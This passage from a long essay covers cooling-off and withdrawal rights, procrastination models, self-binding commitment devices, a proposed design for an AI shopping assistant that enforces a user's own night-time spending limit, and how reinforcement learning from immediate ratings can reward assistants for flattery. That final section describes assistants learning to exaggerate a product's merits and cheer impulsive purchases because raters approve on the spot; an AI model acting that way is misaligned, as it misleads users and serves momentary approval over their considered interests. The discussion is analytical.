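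Those rules are unclear because a streaming subscription could count as either digital content or a digital service. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the earlier consultation, explains why the classification matters. A subscriber might pay 15 euros for a month, watch a whole series in ten days and then try to withdraw. If the subscription is digital content, they may have lost the right to withdraw as soon as they got access, if they had agreed to that. If it is a digital service, they can still withdraw and would pay only for the ten days, or about 5 euros.

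Streaming companies fear that customers will watch what they want and leave. In its consultation, the Commission mentioned "rebalancing" the right in the companies' favour while keeping consumers' ability to change their minds, but did not specify how. A rule that gave subscribers less room to withdraw would treat a subscription more like a downloaded guidebook, which the buyer can use up in an evening. But a subscriber who signed up at 1 a.m. and watched one episode has used very little, and charging them for the days they had access would protect the company without making them pay for the whole month.

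EUbusiness does not describe any change to the 14-day period for undoing the coat purchase. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on the package, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Until they adopt it, the existing right and its exceptions continue to apply.

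## Whether people use the right to undo, and whether it helps them

A right to send back a coat helps a shopper who uses it, and may also help one who doesn't if the shop behaves better because customers can cancel. Researchers have mostly measured how often people cancel, by asking sellers and buyers.

### What sellers say

For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses in 2010, nearly all of them home improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of their right to cancel, usually within three days. Of the businesses giving notice, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled, another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did, and only 3 percent put the figure at 10 percent or more.

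Telling buyers aloud about their right to cancel seemed to make them more likely to use it. Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. One seller who didn't mention it said that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation" by bringing it up.

Sovern didn't decide which sellers would mention the right, so those who did may also have made cancelling easier in other ways. The percentages count businesses rather than buyers. If 2 percent of customers cancel, a contractor with 20 customers a year will have no cancellations in about two years out of three, while a gym with 2,000 members will have about 40. Almost nine in ten businesses refused to take part. Sovern suspects that those who agreed were more conscientious than the rest, in which case the survey missed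 the pushy sellers whose customers had most reason to cancel. Some respondents may have misremembered how often customers backed out, or not wanted to admit it.

Older American surveys, which Sovern reviews, found equally little use. In a 1981 FTC-sponsored survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none who had bought from a direct seller reported using the three-day right to cancel. About 80 percent of these buyers said they knew before agreeing to buy that they could cancel. But few were unhappy with what they bought, and more than 80 percent received it only after the three days were over, so they could reconsider the expense in that time but not try the product.

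### What buyers say

Buyers in the Australian state of Victoria reported using the right more often. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) surveyed 1,500 people by phone and found that 8 percent had used a cooling-off period in the previous two years. Only 43 percent had bought anything that came with one, so nearly one in five of those who could have cancelled did so at least once. The share of contracts cancelled must have been lower, since many people sign more than one in two years. Another 11 percent of those surveyed thought they had used the right, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the law covered what they had done.

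Gas and electricity contracts made up 59 percent of the cancelled purchases. These are unusually easy to undo because the household has nothing to send back and stays with its old supplier, which wants to keep it. One woman signed up with a door-to-door salesman, then rang her old supplier and cancelled the new contract after it offered her a better deal. Someone who regrets buying a massage chair has to return it, without a rival company's help.

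About a quarter of buyers had second thoughts about a purchase, ranging from 15 percent for used cars to 49 percent for things bought from telemarketers. When interviewers asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, 23 percent said the period was already over, 16 percent said they hadn't thought about it and 9 percent said it seemed too hard. Some had become unhappy only after months of using the product, by which time a ten-day right to cancel had expired. One couple paid about 8,000 Australian dollars for an education program that their children soon lost interest in. They said they would have felt uncomfortable returning it within ten days because they hadn't yet given it a proper try.

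### Asking people again

In an Australian experiment, Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University gave 759 people an initial choice in an online survey, then varied how they offered an alternative. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016) reports that nobody switched when they had to get in touch, whether to change their decision or to confirm it. When the researchers contacted participants and asked, 30 percent switched.

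The Consumer Action Law Centre, which campaigns for consumers, had commissioned the research. It concluded that the alternative was "subjectively better" for the 30 percent. That is plausible, but some of them may have switched because being asked made them think they were supposed to. An online survey also gives people little reason to make an effort, and in Victoria, buyers with real money at stake did cancel, so zero probably understates how many people would cancel. The gap between zero and 30 percent is more informative, because the people who acted only when asked already had the option.

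Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* proposes replacing the right to cancel with a duty to confirm. A contract signed at home would lapse unless the buyer contacted the company 24 to 48 hours later, and the company couldn't contact the buyer in the meantime. The ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, a report summary from Australia's consumer regulator, also recommends an "opt in" approach for unsolicited sales. Harrison argues that customers who want the product badly enough will confirm. His own experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people did nothing whether they had to make contact to cancel or to confirm. A duty to confirm would stop many bad doorstep sales, but it would probably also stop some that buyers were happy with.

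### Why so few people cancel

The simplest explanation is that buyers don't know they have the right to cancel. In Victoria, 34 percent didn't know this when they made the purchase. Of the used-car buyers who had heard of the right, only about a third knew that it lasted three days. But only 3 percent of dissatisfied buyers gave ignorance as their reason for not cancelling, so better notices would solve only part of the problem.

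Owners also grow attached to things, even ones they didn't choose. In an experiment Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap for the other. Attachment can also begin before delivery. In another study, merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like it more. A shopper may therefore start to think of the coat as theirs while it is still in a warehouse.

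People tend to leave things as they are, even when they aren't attached to what they have. In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated a well-known 1988 study of this tendency and found support for it in three of four scenarios.

Cancelling also means admitting a mistake, often to the person who made the sale. *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013) suggests that changing a decision may have a downside of its own, perhaps because people regret changed decisions more. Lisa, a mother from Victoria, had bought an education program for more than 6,000 dollars after hours of sales pressure. She argued with her husband for days about whether to cancel, then saw a television report about families caught by similar sales pitches. The report made her less willing to cancel, because she would have had to admit how stupid she felt. She also feared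 that the salesman would demand a reason and reject it, although the law didn't require one.

### Cancelling tomorrow

Some people intend to cancel but keep putting it off. The beta-delta model explains how this can happen even when the refund is worth far more than the effort. Suppose the shopper with the 150-euro coat has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and no longer wants the coat at all. Cancelling and posting it back is as unpleasant as losing 10 euros. The refund will arrive later whichever day they act, so they always discount it to 0.7 × 150 = 105 euros.

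On the first day, they compare two plans:

Cancel today: 105 − 10 = 95

Cancel tomorrow: 0.7 × (150 − 10) = 98

If undoing a purchase today feels like a nuisance of 10 and undoing it tomorrow feels like 7, the shopper waits. Economists call someone like this naive, because the shopper expects to act tomorrow and doesn't foresee making the same comparison then. The shopper keeps postponing for as long as another day remains.

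On the fourteenth day, people who have put off cancelling must choose between 95 and nothing, since waiting any longer would mean losing the refund. They cancel because of the deadline, and they have lost nothing by waiting until then.

It doesn't help everyone. If the refund were worth 12 euros, the shopper would plan each day to cancel the next day, because 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 is more than zero. But on the last day the refund feels like 8.4 euros and the nuisance like 10, so they let the right lapse. With these numbers, the shopper never claims a refund between 10 and about 14.3 euros, even though they had earlier judged it worth claiming.

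A subscription without a deadline is worse. Suppose it costs 1 euro a day and cancelling takes the same effort as before, worth 10 euros. As the subscriber sees it today, each postponement saves 3 euros' worth of effort and costs 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 euros in fees. They could put off cancelling every day for a year and lose 365 euros.

Shoppers may miss even a generous deadline because they forget. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each day that a shopper permanently forgets to return the coat. If they put it off until the last of 14 days, the chance that they still remember after 13 postponements is 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. With a 30-day period, the chance would fall to about 23 percent. A longer period gives people more time to find faults, but it also gives procrastinators more time to forget. The risk falls on shoppers who trust their memory. Someone who recognised the risk wouldn't wait,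 because another day's delay would cost them 0.05 × 0.7 × 140 = 4.9 in expected refund and save only 3 in effort.

A reminder on the thirteenth day would solve this shopper's problem, but a better explanation of the law on the first day would not. For the 12-euro refund, a simpler procedure would help and a reminder would not. If the effort of cancelling bothered the shopper only as much as losing 2 euros, they would cancel on the last day.

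Real cancellations partly fit this pattern. Consumer Affairs Victoria found that people often cancelled just after signing or just before the cooling-off period ended. Those who cancelled late may have been procrastinating, although some were probably still deciding. Sovern also cites research in which consumers expected to have time to opt out later but then felt too busy.

### What low use cannot show

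Few cancellations could mean that people are keeping things they don't want, or that sellers have stopped pressuring them to buy. One Victorian telecommunications company had a cancellation rate of 20 percent while its sales staff used the cooling-off period to persuade hesitant customers to sign. Handling cancellations took time, so the company told its staff to stop using this tactic, and the rate fell to 5 percent. Customers were probably better off afterwards, even though fewer of them cancelled.

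Sovern doubts that the right deters many sellers, because cancellations are so rare that a dishonest seller has little to fear from them. That argument is weaker for firms like the telecommunications company, where one in five customers cancelled, than for the contractors in the survey, more than four-fifths of whom said the right had cost them little or nothing. When the FTC's researchers interviewed executives in 1981, most of those who knew their company's earlier practices said it had let customers cancel even before the law required it, usually with more than three days to do so.

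Other buyers don't need the right because they have already had time to think. Victoria makes people wait at least 21 days between receiving a retirement village's documents and signing. The village operators told the researchers that nobody had ever cancelled in the three days after signing.

High use can also be a bad sign. A company in Victoria, Australia, that sold wealth-education courses at high-energy seminars once emphasized its refund period, and around 70 percent of buyers asked for their money back. After that, it stopped drawing attention to refunds. The right worked very well for those buyers, but the high refund rate mainly shows how badly the courses had been sold.

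The right to cancel can also lead people to buy things they later regret. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) reports that salespeople use the right to close sales, and an introduction agency in Victoria said that it "definitely helps" clients commit. Suppose a salesman persuades ten doubtful people to sign by telling them they can always cancel. If all ten change their minds but only three get round to cancelling, seven are left with something they would otherwise have refused. No study here counts such buyers. In Sovern's survey, 31 percent of sellers thought the right made customers more willing to buy, and 58 percent thought it didn't.

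A better test would follow people who wanted to cancel before the deadline and count how many succeeded. It would also have to compare sales in places with and without the right to capture any change in how sellers behave.

### Why shoppers do return clothes

People undo ordinary shop purchases more readily. Sovern cites industry figures that put returns at almost 9 percent of American retail sales in 2012 and about 7 percent at online shops in 2008. Both figures are old and include gifts and goods that never came with a legal right to cancel, and the 2012 figure also includes fraudulent returns. Even so, they are well above the 2 percent or less that most of Sovern's contractors reported.

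Much of the difference probably comes from what the customer knows and has to do. A shopper who tries on a coat can see at once that it doesn't fit, but a homeowner who has signed for a new kitchen has only a drawing to go by. The shopper can return the coat through a returns desk or web form that handles many returns a day, while the homeowner has to cancel by ringing the contractor who sat at their table.

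In a 2016 meta-analysis of earlier studies, Narayan Janakiraman and colleagues found that lenient return policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Longer return periods were associated with fewer returns, possibly because shoppers grow attached to goods they keep for longer, or put off returning them until they forget. Retailers therefore have a commercial reason to offer long return periods, and a 60-day period may not protect customers better than a 14-day one.

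### The cost of keeping options open

Even a right that people can easily use may make them less happy with what they keep. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes a photography course in which 64 Harvard students photographed things that mattered to them and made two prints. Each student had to give one print away, supposedly for the organisers' files in England. Some could swap it for the other within a few days, and the experimenter promised to phone them before posting it. The rest had to make a final choice immediately. The students who could change their minds liked the print they kept less than those who could not.

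Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. In another study, with art posters, most participants wanted to be able to change their minds, even though having that option again reduced their satisfaction. Gilbert and Ebert explain that people make the best of an outcome once they can't alter it. For example, a buyer who can still return a cramped sports car keeps noticing the lack of legroom, but once they can't return it, they enjoy how snug it is.

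Later studies extend the photography experiment rather than repeat it, but they support its basic finding and offer explanations. *Reversible decisions* (2013), which reports three studies, suggests in its subtitle that people who can reverse a decision see the faults of what they chose and the merits of what they gave up. *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, a Leiden Psychology Blog post by one of the researchers, likewise says that the option draws attention to whatever lowers satisfaction. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (*Reversibility*, 2020) found in two studies that reversible decisions reduced satisfaction when people chose on quality, which they distinguish from choosing on taste. A right to return might therefore reduce satisfaction more for a shopper comparing two laptops than for one choosing between a blue scarf and a green one.

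This finding is a weak argument against letting people return things. The students chose between two prints that they had made themselves and presumably liked, so a wrong choice did them very little harm. Someone with a coat that doesn't fit would be much worse off if they couldn't return it than if they spent two weeks noticing its faults. The return period is also partly meant for finding faults. The finding matters more when both options are good. For example, a user who has booked one of two pleasant hotels would probably enjoy the holiday more if they stopped checking the other one.

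### How an assistant could help someone cancel

An assistant could remove several of these obstacles without any change in the law. When the shopper orders the coat, it can record when the withdrawal period ends, and correct the date if delivery is late. On 16 March, three days before the deadline, it can ask whether the shopper wants to keep the coat. If not, it can email the shop, save proof of the email, arrange a collection and check that the refund arrives. The shopper still has to put the coat in a box. If this help reduces the nuisance from 10 euros to 2, the shopper with a β of 0.7 would act on the last day for any refund above about 2.90 euros.

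Asking "Shall I return the coat you bought when it was freezing?" pushes the shopper towards a return, while "Are you enjoying your new coat?" pushes them towards keeping it. The assistant should make both answers equally easy and mention any return postage. If it gets no reply, it should normally ask once more and then leave the purchase alone, because the shopper may just be busy. If it sent the coat back, they could lose something they planned to wear just because they didn't reply, much as people can keep things they don't want because they never get round to returning them.

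Because the EU withdrawal right doesn't cover the 640-euro flight, the assistant has to arrange a way out when it buys the ticket, for example by paying 60 euros more for a refundable fare. If there is a 20 percent chance that the user will want to cancel, the refund is worth 128 euros if they always follow through, but only 32 if they do so a quarter of the time. In the second case, the refundable fare would waste the user's money and mostly just reassure them at 1 a.m. A reminder at breakfast with an offer to cancel on the spot could bring the value back close to 128 euros.

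For the same reason, an assistant should be careful about saying "you can always cancel" while the user is deciding. Salespeople use that line to get doubtful customers to sign. Saying it is fairer if the assistant also mentions the fee and the deadline, and will raise the matter again.

An assistant's help is most valuable when a seller makes cancelling difficult. The Australian consumer research centre CPRC (2024) describes subscriptions that are hard to cancel and cost customers time and money. One man in the Victorian study tried to cancel some holiday vouchers the day after buying them by phone. The company told him to wait for the package, which arrived while he was away for four weeks, and then refused to deal with his sons. He got his money back only after Consumer Affairs Victoria stepped in. An assistant could have sent a dated notice on the first day and kept following up. It could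 also spare someone like Lisa a conversation with the salesman. Some introduction agencies ring clients who try to cancel, and one said that only a third of those clients went on to cancel. If the assistant takes that call, it should still pass on any real offer, since a few clients may prefer a cheaper contract to none.

If Gilbert and Ebert are right, reminders can also do harm. An assistant that asked every evening whether the user still liked the coat would keep them looking for faults. Asking once near the deadline, after they have had time to try it on, would interfere much less. Once they decide to keep it, the assistant can stop asking and stop showing them other coats.

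Cancellation rights are cheap for many businesses partly because so few customers use them. If millions of AI assistants began cancelling unwanted purchases on time, shops would get more goods back and pass some of the cost on to other customers through higher prices or return fees. Retailers that now profit from forgotten deadlines might shorten their voluntary return periods to the legal minimum. But they would also have less to gain from hurrying people into purchases, because more of those sales would be cancelled.

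## Binding oneself in advance

A right to cancel requires the buyer to act after the purchase, when they may forget or put it off. Self-binding lets them act beforehand, for example by telling their assistant not to make purchases over 300 euros between midnight and 7 a.m.

Any such rule also needs a way to decide whether and how fast the user can lift it. The 300-euro rule is only a reminder if the user can lift it at 1 a.m. by typing "ignore that", but if they can never lift it, it could keep them from reaching a dying relative.

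Self-binding partly answers the worry about paternalism, because an assistant that holds off booking the 640-euro flight under this rule is following the user's instruction, not its own view of their finances. The user chose the amount and the hours, and setting a rule is optional.

But the request at 1 a.m. is an instruction too, and people normally change an instruction by giving a new one. A diner who orders soup and then asks for salad should get the salad. The user's rule is different because they made it for the moment when they would want to break it. That is a good reason to follow the rule if they foresaw this kind of moment, but they may have been thinking of shoes and headphones rather than a quarrel. Calm people also underestimate how strongly they will feel later, so the user may not have understood what they were agreeing to. The user may not even have been calm if they wrote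 the rule at 2 a.m., disgusted with themselves after a shopping spree.

### Savings and cigarettes

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would agree to restrict access to their own savings with no other benefit. With a small bank in the Philippines, they offered 710 current or former clients a savings account called SEED. Clients chose a date or a target amount, which they couldn't change later, and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, but 28 percent of those offered it signed up. After a year, the average balance of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's, an increase equal to about 81 percent of what clients had held before.

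The results varied a lot between clients. Half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 clients with a target amount reached it within the year. Among clients who had chosen a date, 110 accounts matured, and clients left the money in 109 of them for another round. They probably didn't resent having been bound, although they may also have left the money in because it took little effort.

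Some of the gain may have come from encouragement. The bank sent marketers to a third group to promote saving in ordinary accounts, and the difference between that group's average gain and the SEED group's could have been due to chance. However, people in the SEED group were more likely to have increased their savings at all. Some clients may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves.

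A commitment to stop smoking is easier to interpret. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with the same bank and recruited 2,000 smokers. Some could open an account, pay into it for six months without withdrawing anything, and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't turn up. Only 11 percent of those offered the contract signed it, and they put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

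Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer helped only the 11 percent who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points. People knew the test date in advance and could pass by giving up for a few days, so the researchers also ran a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. The difference was then 3.4 to 5.7 points, depending on how they counted people they couldn't test. Using the same counting methods, 9 to 15 percent of the control group had quit.

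The contract helped a minority of signers a great deal, but two-thirds still failed and lost their deposits. Some of those who failed may have smoked less for a while, and they had generally deposited less than those who succeeded.

### Limits on phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested a commitment without a fine. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave a random group an Android app that could block other apps after a daily time limit. Participants set their own limits, and any change took effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, the group with access to limits spent 22 minutes a day less on social media, browsers and YouTube, a 16 percent reduction. In the final weeks, 78 percent still had limits strict enough to constrain their use. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

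The researchers randomly assigned the app's users to five groups. In four of them, people who reached a limit could ask for more time and get it after 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the group. The fifth group couldn't get more time. But anyone could switch the limits off for good, and about 4 percent did.

A two-minute delay might be enough because, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reason in their policy brief *Digital addiction*, people are less tempted when deciding about a few minutes from now than about this instant. This fits the beta-delta model, in which a delay works when it comes between the decision and the reward. People may abandon a rule altogether if they can never relax it, but a rule they can relax at once barely restricts them. The built-in limits on Apple and Google phones mostly allow an immediate override. In June 2026 the economists were still working out which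 delay is best.

The results probably overstate what a limit would do if a phone just offered it in a menu. Allcott and colleagues surveyed participants about how much time they would ideally spend on each app, then encouraged them to set matching limits. They report that 89 percent set limits under these conditions, and note that few people use the tools already on their phones. The limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone, but the improvement in overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero.

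Choosing one's own goal may help. ScienceAlert reports on a 2026 experiment with 149 volunteers over 35 days, in which phone use fell further on average among people who chose their own target for cutting down. However, a badly chosen limit can backfire. *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent more time on an app unless the limit was very low, perhaps because they treated it as an allowance. In one experiment, nearly 300 people used TikTok for two days without a limit and two days with one. Because everyone set a limit, there was no comparison group to show whether something else had changed between the two periods.

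People also lift a restriction without wanting to lose it. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) let users of a self-control tool weaken it and choose how long the change should last. Users most often turned the restriction off entirely but asked the tool to try again on their next visit, and they did this repeatedly. A user who overrides a spending rule tonight may still want it tomorrow, so an assistant shouldn't treat an override as a request to delete the rule.

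### Promises too weak to keep

Many people choose a commitment that is too weak for them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered people in another part of the Philippines an account that required a deposit every week or two. Clients chose their own penalty, of at least 150 or 250 pesos, for falling three instalments behind. On average, the offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos, nearly three times as much as when a comparison group was offered an account like SEED. But of the 114 people who accepted, 55 percent defaulted and paid a penalty, typically around a day's wage.

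Bad luck is unlikely to explain the defaults. Illness, floods and lost jobs would have interrupted savings plans at any stage, yet 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposit after the opening one. Four-fifths of clients had chosen the lowest penalty allowed. John suggests that they knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it.

The buyer with a β of 0.7 can illustrate this. The purchase brings pleasure worth 110 now and costs worth 140 later. To stop themselves, the buyer promises in advance to pay a penalty P later if they give in. They will resist if:

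β × (140 + P) > 110

With the true β of 0.7, the penalty has to be above about 17 to deter the purchase. If the buyer believes their β is 0.78, a penalty of 5 looks sufficient, because 0.78 × 145 is about 113. But when the time comes, the later costs and the penalty together feel like only 0.7 × 145 = 101.5, so the buyer makes the purchase and also pays the penalty. They would have been better off with no commitment or with a penalty of 20.

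Other people accept commitments they may not want. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the certain one, so economists usually take accepting it as a sign that someone wants help with self-control. Almost half accepted. But between 27 and 34 percent also accepted an offer of $80 only if they went *fewer* than a set number of times. People who accepted a contract to reach a given number of visits were also more likely to accept one to stay below it.

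Few people can need help both to exercise more and to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many misjudged what an unfamiliar offer was worth. When they told members how often they had gone to the gym, and that members tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer wanted the contracts for more visits. Those contracts did increase exercise. A group randomly given the 12-visit incentive made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. Yet the researchers estimate that the average person who signed lost the equivalent of $8 to $19, depending on the contract, because many missed the target and others crammed in visits at the end.

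Allcott and colleagues reply that this criticism applies less to their phone limits. Their participants kept and adjusted the limits for twelve weeks instead of accepting a strange contract once, and people who reported more trouble with their phones used the limits more. This is a fair reply, and it applies to assistants too. Saying yes once to a spending limit is weak evidence that a user wants one, and the evidence is much better if they keep the limit after it has stopped a few purchases.

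### How gamblers and patients change their minds

Gambling regulators have had to decide what happens when someone who asked for a ban wants to return. In Great Britain, a scheme called GAMSTOP lets people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't end the ban early, and it continues after the chosen period until they ask to lift it and wait another 24 hours. Online deposit limits are less strict. Operators lower a limit as soon as they can, but raising one requires a 24-hour wait and a second confirmation from the customer.

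Self-exclusion restricts a gambler only where somebody enforces it. Missouri at first permanently banned people on its self-exclusion list from its casinos, but later let them apply to leave the list after five years. Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had joined the list four to ten years earlier. Most had cut down their gambling, but half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino during the ban had succeeded. The interviewees credited signing up about as much as the enforcement. People who join such a list have already decided to stop, so some of them would have cut down without it.

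Release works differently under psychiatric advance directives. A person with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that doctors should admit them to hospital during a manic episode even if they object at the time. Whether the objection counts can depend on the patient's capacity, meaning their ability to understand and weigh the decision. In some US states, patients can't revoke a directive while they lack capacity. Washington State lets patients decide in advance whether they can revoke theirs during such a period.

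Few patients write a directive without help. In a 2006 American trial by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues, 61 percent of patients completed one or appointed a proxy after a session with a trained facilitator, compared with 3 percent of those who only received information. A 2022 French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues offered patients help from people who had experienced mental illness themselves. Over the following year, 27 percent of this group were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 40 percent of the control group. Talking through a crisis plan with a peer may have contributed to the difference, so the trial doesn't show that holding patients to their earlier wishes caused it. Doctors can also often override a directive, for example in an emergency.

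An assistant should not copy the capacity test. Someone who is furious after a quarrel can usually still understand what a flight costs, and a chatbot is in no position to declare them incapable. A fixed delay, like the one for deposit limits, does not require the assistant to judge the user's capacity.

### A specification for an assistant

The user starts by giving a standing instruction, which applies until they change it, such as a 300-euro limit on late-night purchases. The assistant should repeat it back with examples: "I would stop you from buying a 350-euro coat at 1 a.m., but not a 250-euro one. Is that right?" This would catch some of the misunderstandings that Carrera and colleagues found. The assistant can also ask what the rule is for, and whether two tickets for the same trip count as one purchase. Otherwise the user could get around the limit by buying the outward and return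 flights separately.

The assistant then needs to know how quickly the rule can change. These settings would suit the 300-euro limit.

| The user asks to | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Lower the limit to 200 euros | At once |
| Undo that change within a day | At once, but only back to 300 euros |
| Raise the limit or delete the rule | Once they confirm the next day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. |
| Make an emergency purchase | At once, and the rule stays in place |

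Phone Dashboard, the app in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, delayed both stricter and looser limits. For spending, it makes more sense to delay only the looser ones, as British gambling rules do, because a user who feels a shopping spree coming on needs the stricter limit immediately. But people can also tighten a limit in a bad mood. Someone ashamed of a purchase might cut theirs to 20 euros and find the next night that they can't pay for a taxi. Letting them return to the old limit without a delay solves this problem and still keeps them from exceeding that limit.

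The confirmation has to come during the day because a 24-hour delay that starts at 1 a.m. also ends at 1 a.m., when the user might be just as angry or tired. If they don't confirm, the old rule should stay. The length of the delay should also depend on the temptation. Two minutes may be enough for a video app, but anger after a quarrel can last until morning.

The emergency exit is the hardest part to design. Ashraf and colleagues allowed SEED clients to withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move, but only with documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exits in the first six months. Nobody used the similar exits in John's accounts either, although 45 percent of the people surveyed had at least one emergency in that time. Many of those emergencies, such as a lost job, wouldn't have qualified, and some clients may have thought the small sums locked away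 weren't worth the paperwork.

An assistant can't reasonably demand proof of an emergency at 1 a.m. It should accept the user's word, because wrongly refusing someone in danger is far worse than allowing a purchase they regret. Some users will lie to book their flight, but having to lie will deter others, and the assistant can mention the emergency claim the next day. If a user has claimed four emergencies in a month, the rule is either too strict or too weak, and they can decide which when they are calm.

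The assistant should avoid fines. Users are likely to set them too low to deter them, and a user who gives in then pays the fine on top of the purchase. A company that kept the fines would also profit whenever its users failed. Blocking the purchase for a few hours does less harm than a fine when users have misjudged themselves.

Rules also go out of date. After three months, the assistant could tell the user which purchases the limit stopped, which of those they made the next day anyway, and how often they used the exit. It could then ask whether to keep the rule. A user who bought everything the next morning has learned that the limit only delays their purchases. One who bought almost nothing may want to extend it, although they should consider whether they missed anything they would have enjoyed.

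### The flight under a 300-euro rule

At 1 a.m. the user asks for the 640-euro flight, and the assistant replies that the user's own night-time rule blocks the purchase until 7. If the plane leaves in ten days, the rule imposes only a six-hour wait, which the user chose. They don't need to lift the rule, because they can ask again at 7.

Suppose the user answers, "Forget the rule, just book it." The assistant doesn't buy the ticket, but it records a request to delete the rule, which the user can confirm after 9 a.m. This is defensible because the user set the rule for requests like this one and agreed to the delay when they set it. The rule restricts only the assistant, so a user who wants a firmer barrier would have to arrange one with their bank.

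If the plane leaves at 6 a.m., the rule would prevent the trip instead of delaying it, which the user may never have considered. The assistant should point this out and ask whether they need the emergency exit. It should book the flight if they say their father is in hospital or that they don't feel safe at home tonight, even though that second reason comes from the quarrel.

The difficult reply is, "It's not an emergency, but I made that rule to stop buying shoes, and this is different." The user could well be right. If they told the assistant last month that the rule was for online shopping, the assistant should book the flight. If they said it was for "anything I do when I'm upset", the rule applies. If they never gave a reason, the assistant has only the wording of the rule, which covers the flight, and the user's claim now that they didn't mean it to. Following the wording could make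 the user miss a trip they had good reason to take. Giving way would let them avoid the rule by making the same argument whenever they were upset enough to try. The assistant could have avoided guessing by asking last month, "What should I do if you tell me this time is different?"

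## What assistants learn from immediate approval and from later judgement

An assistant can obey a user's 300-euro rule and still encourage them to claim an emergency. How it answers an angry request at 1 a.m. depends largely on its training, part of which uses people's ratings of answers. People usually give these ratings right after reading an answer, before they have acted on it or had time to reconsider.

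### From ratings to behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then train it on examples of good answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as saying its examples come from humans or existing models.

Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives every answer a score, r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

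Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A to the flight request is "You deserve a break! Shall I book it?" and answer B is "You said you were saving. Do you still want it?" If 70 of 100 raters prefer A on the spot, a reward model trained on their choices will score A about 0.85 higher than B. If the developer asked the same people the next morning and only 40 still preferred A, a model trained on those later choices would score A about 0.41 lower than B.

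Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to give answers that score higher, usually with a penalty, λ (lambda), for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For an assistant that started out giving A and B equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

Share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85/λ))

With a λ of 1, the assistant gives answer A 70 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With a λ of 0.25, it gives A 97 percent of the time. Training can therefore turn a moderate majority into nearly uniform behaviour, and the 30 people who wanted the reminder would hardly ever get it.

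This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but the assistant still learns from the same choices. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), companies now also train on artificial examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central.

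Immediate ratings work well when a rater can check the answer, as with a sum or a translation. Advice is harder to rate because its value depends on what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that raters have to predict the outcome, and that the answer influences their prediction. If a shopping assistant exaggerates a television's good points and leaves out the bad ones, the customer expects to like it and gives a high rating, so training on such ratings rewards the exaggeration.

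Ratings from users also carry more of the momentary want into training than ratings from hired raters, because a user may tap "thumbs up" at 1 a.m. while angry with someone, and a hired rater compares the answers without that anger.

### When longer use means less welfare

Companies can also learn from how long people keep using a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

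In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as videos, and has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive. After each item there is a probability p that it wants another, and then the user continues without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and q is the probability after each item that it still wants more. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. On average:

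Welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

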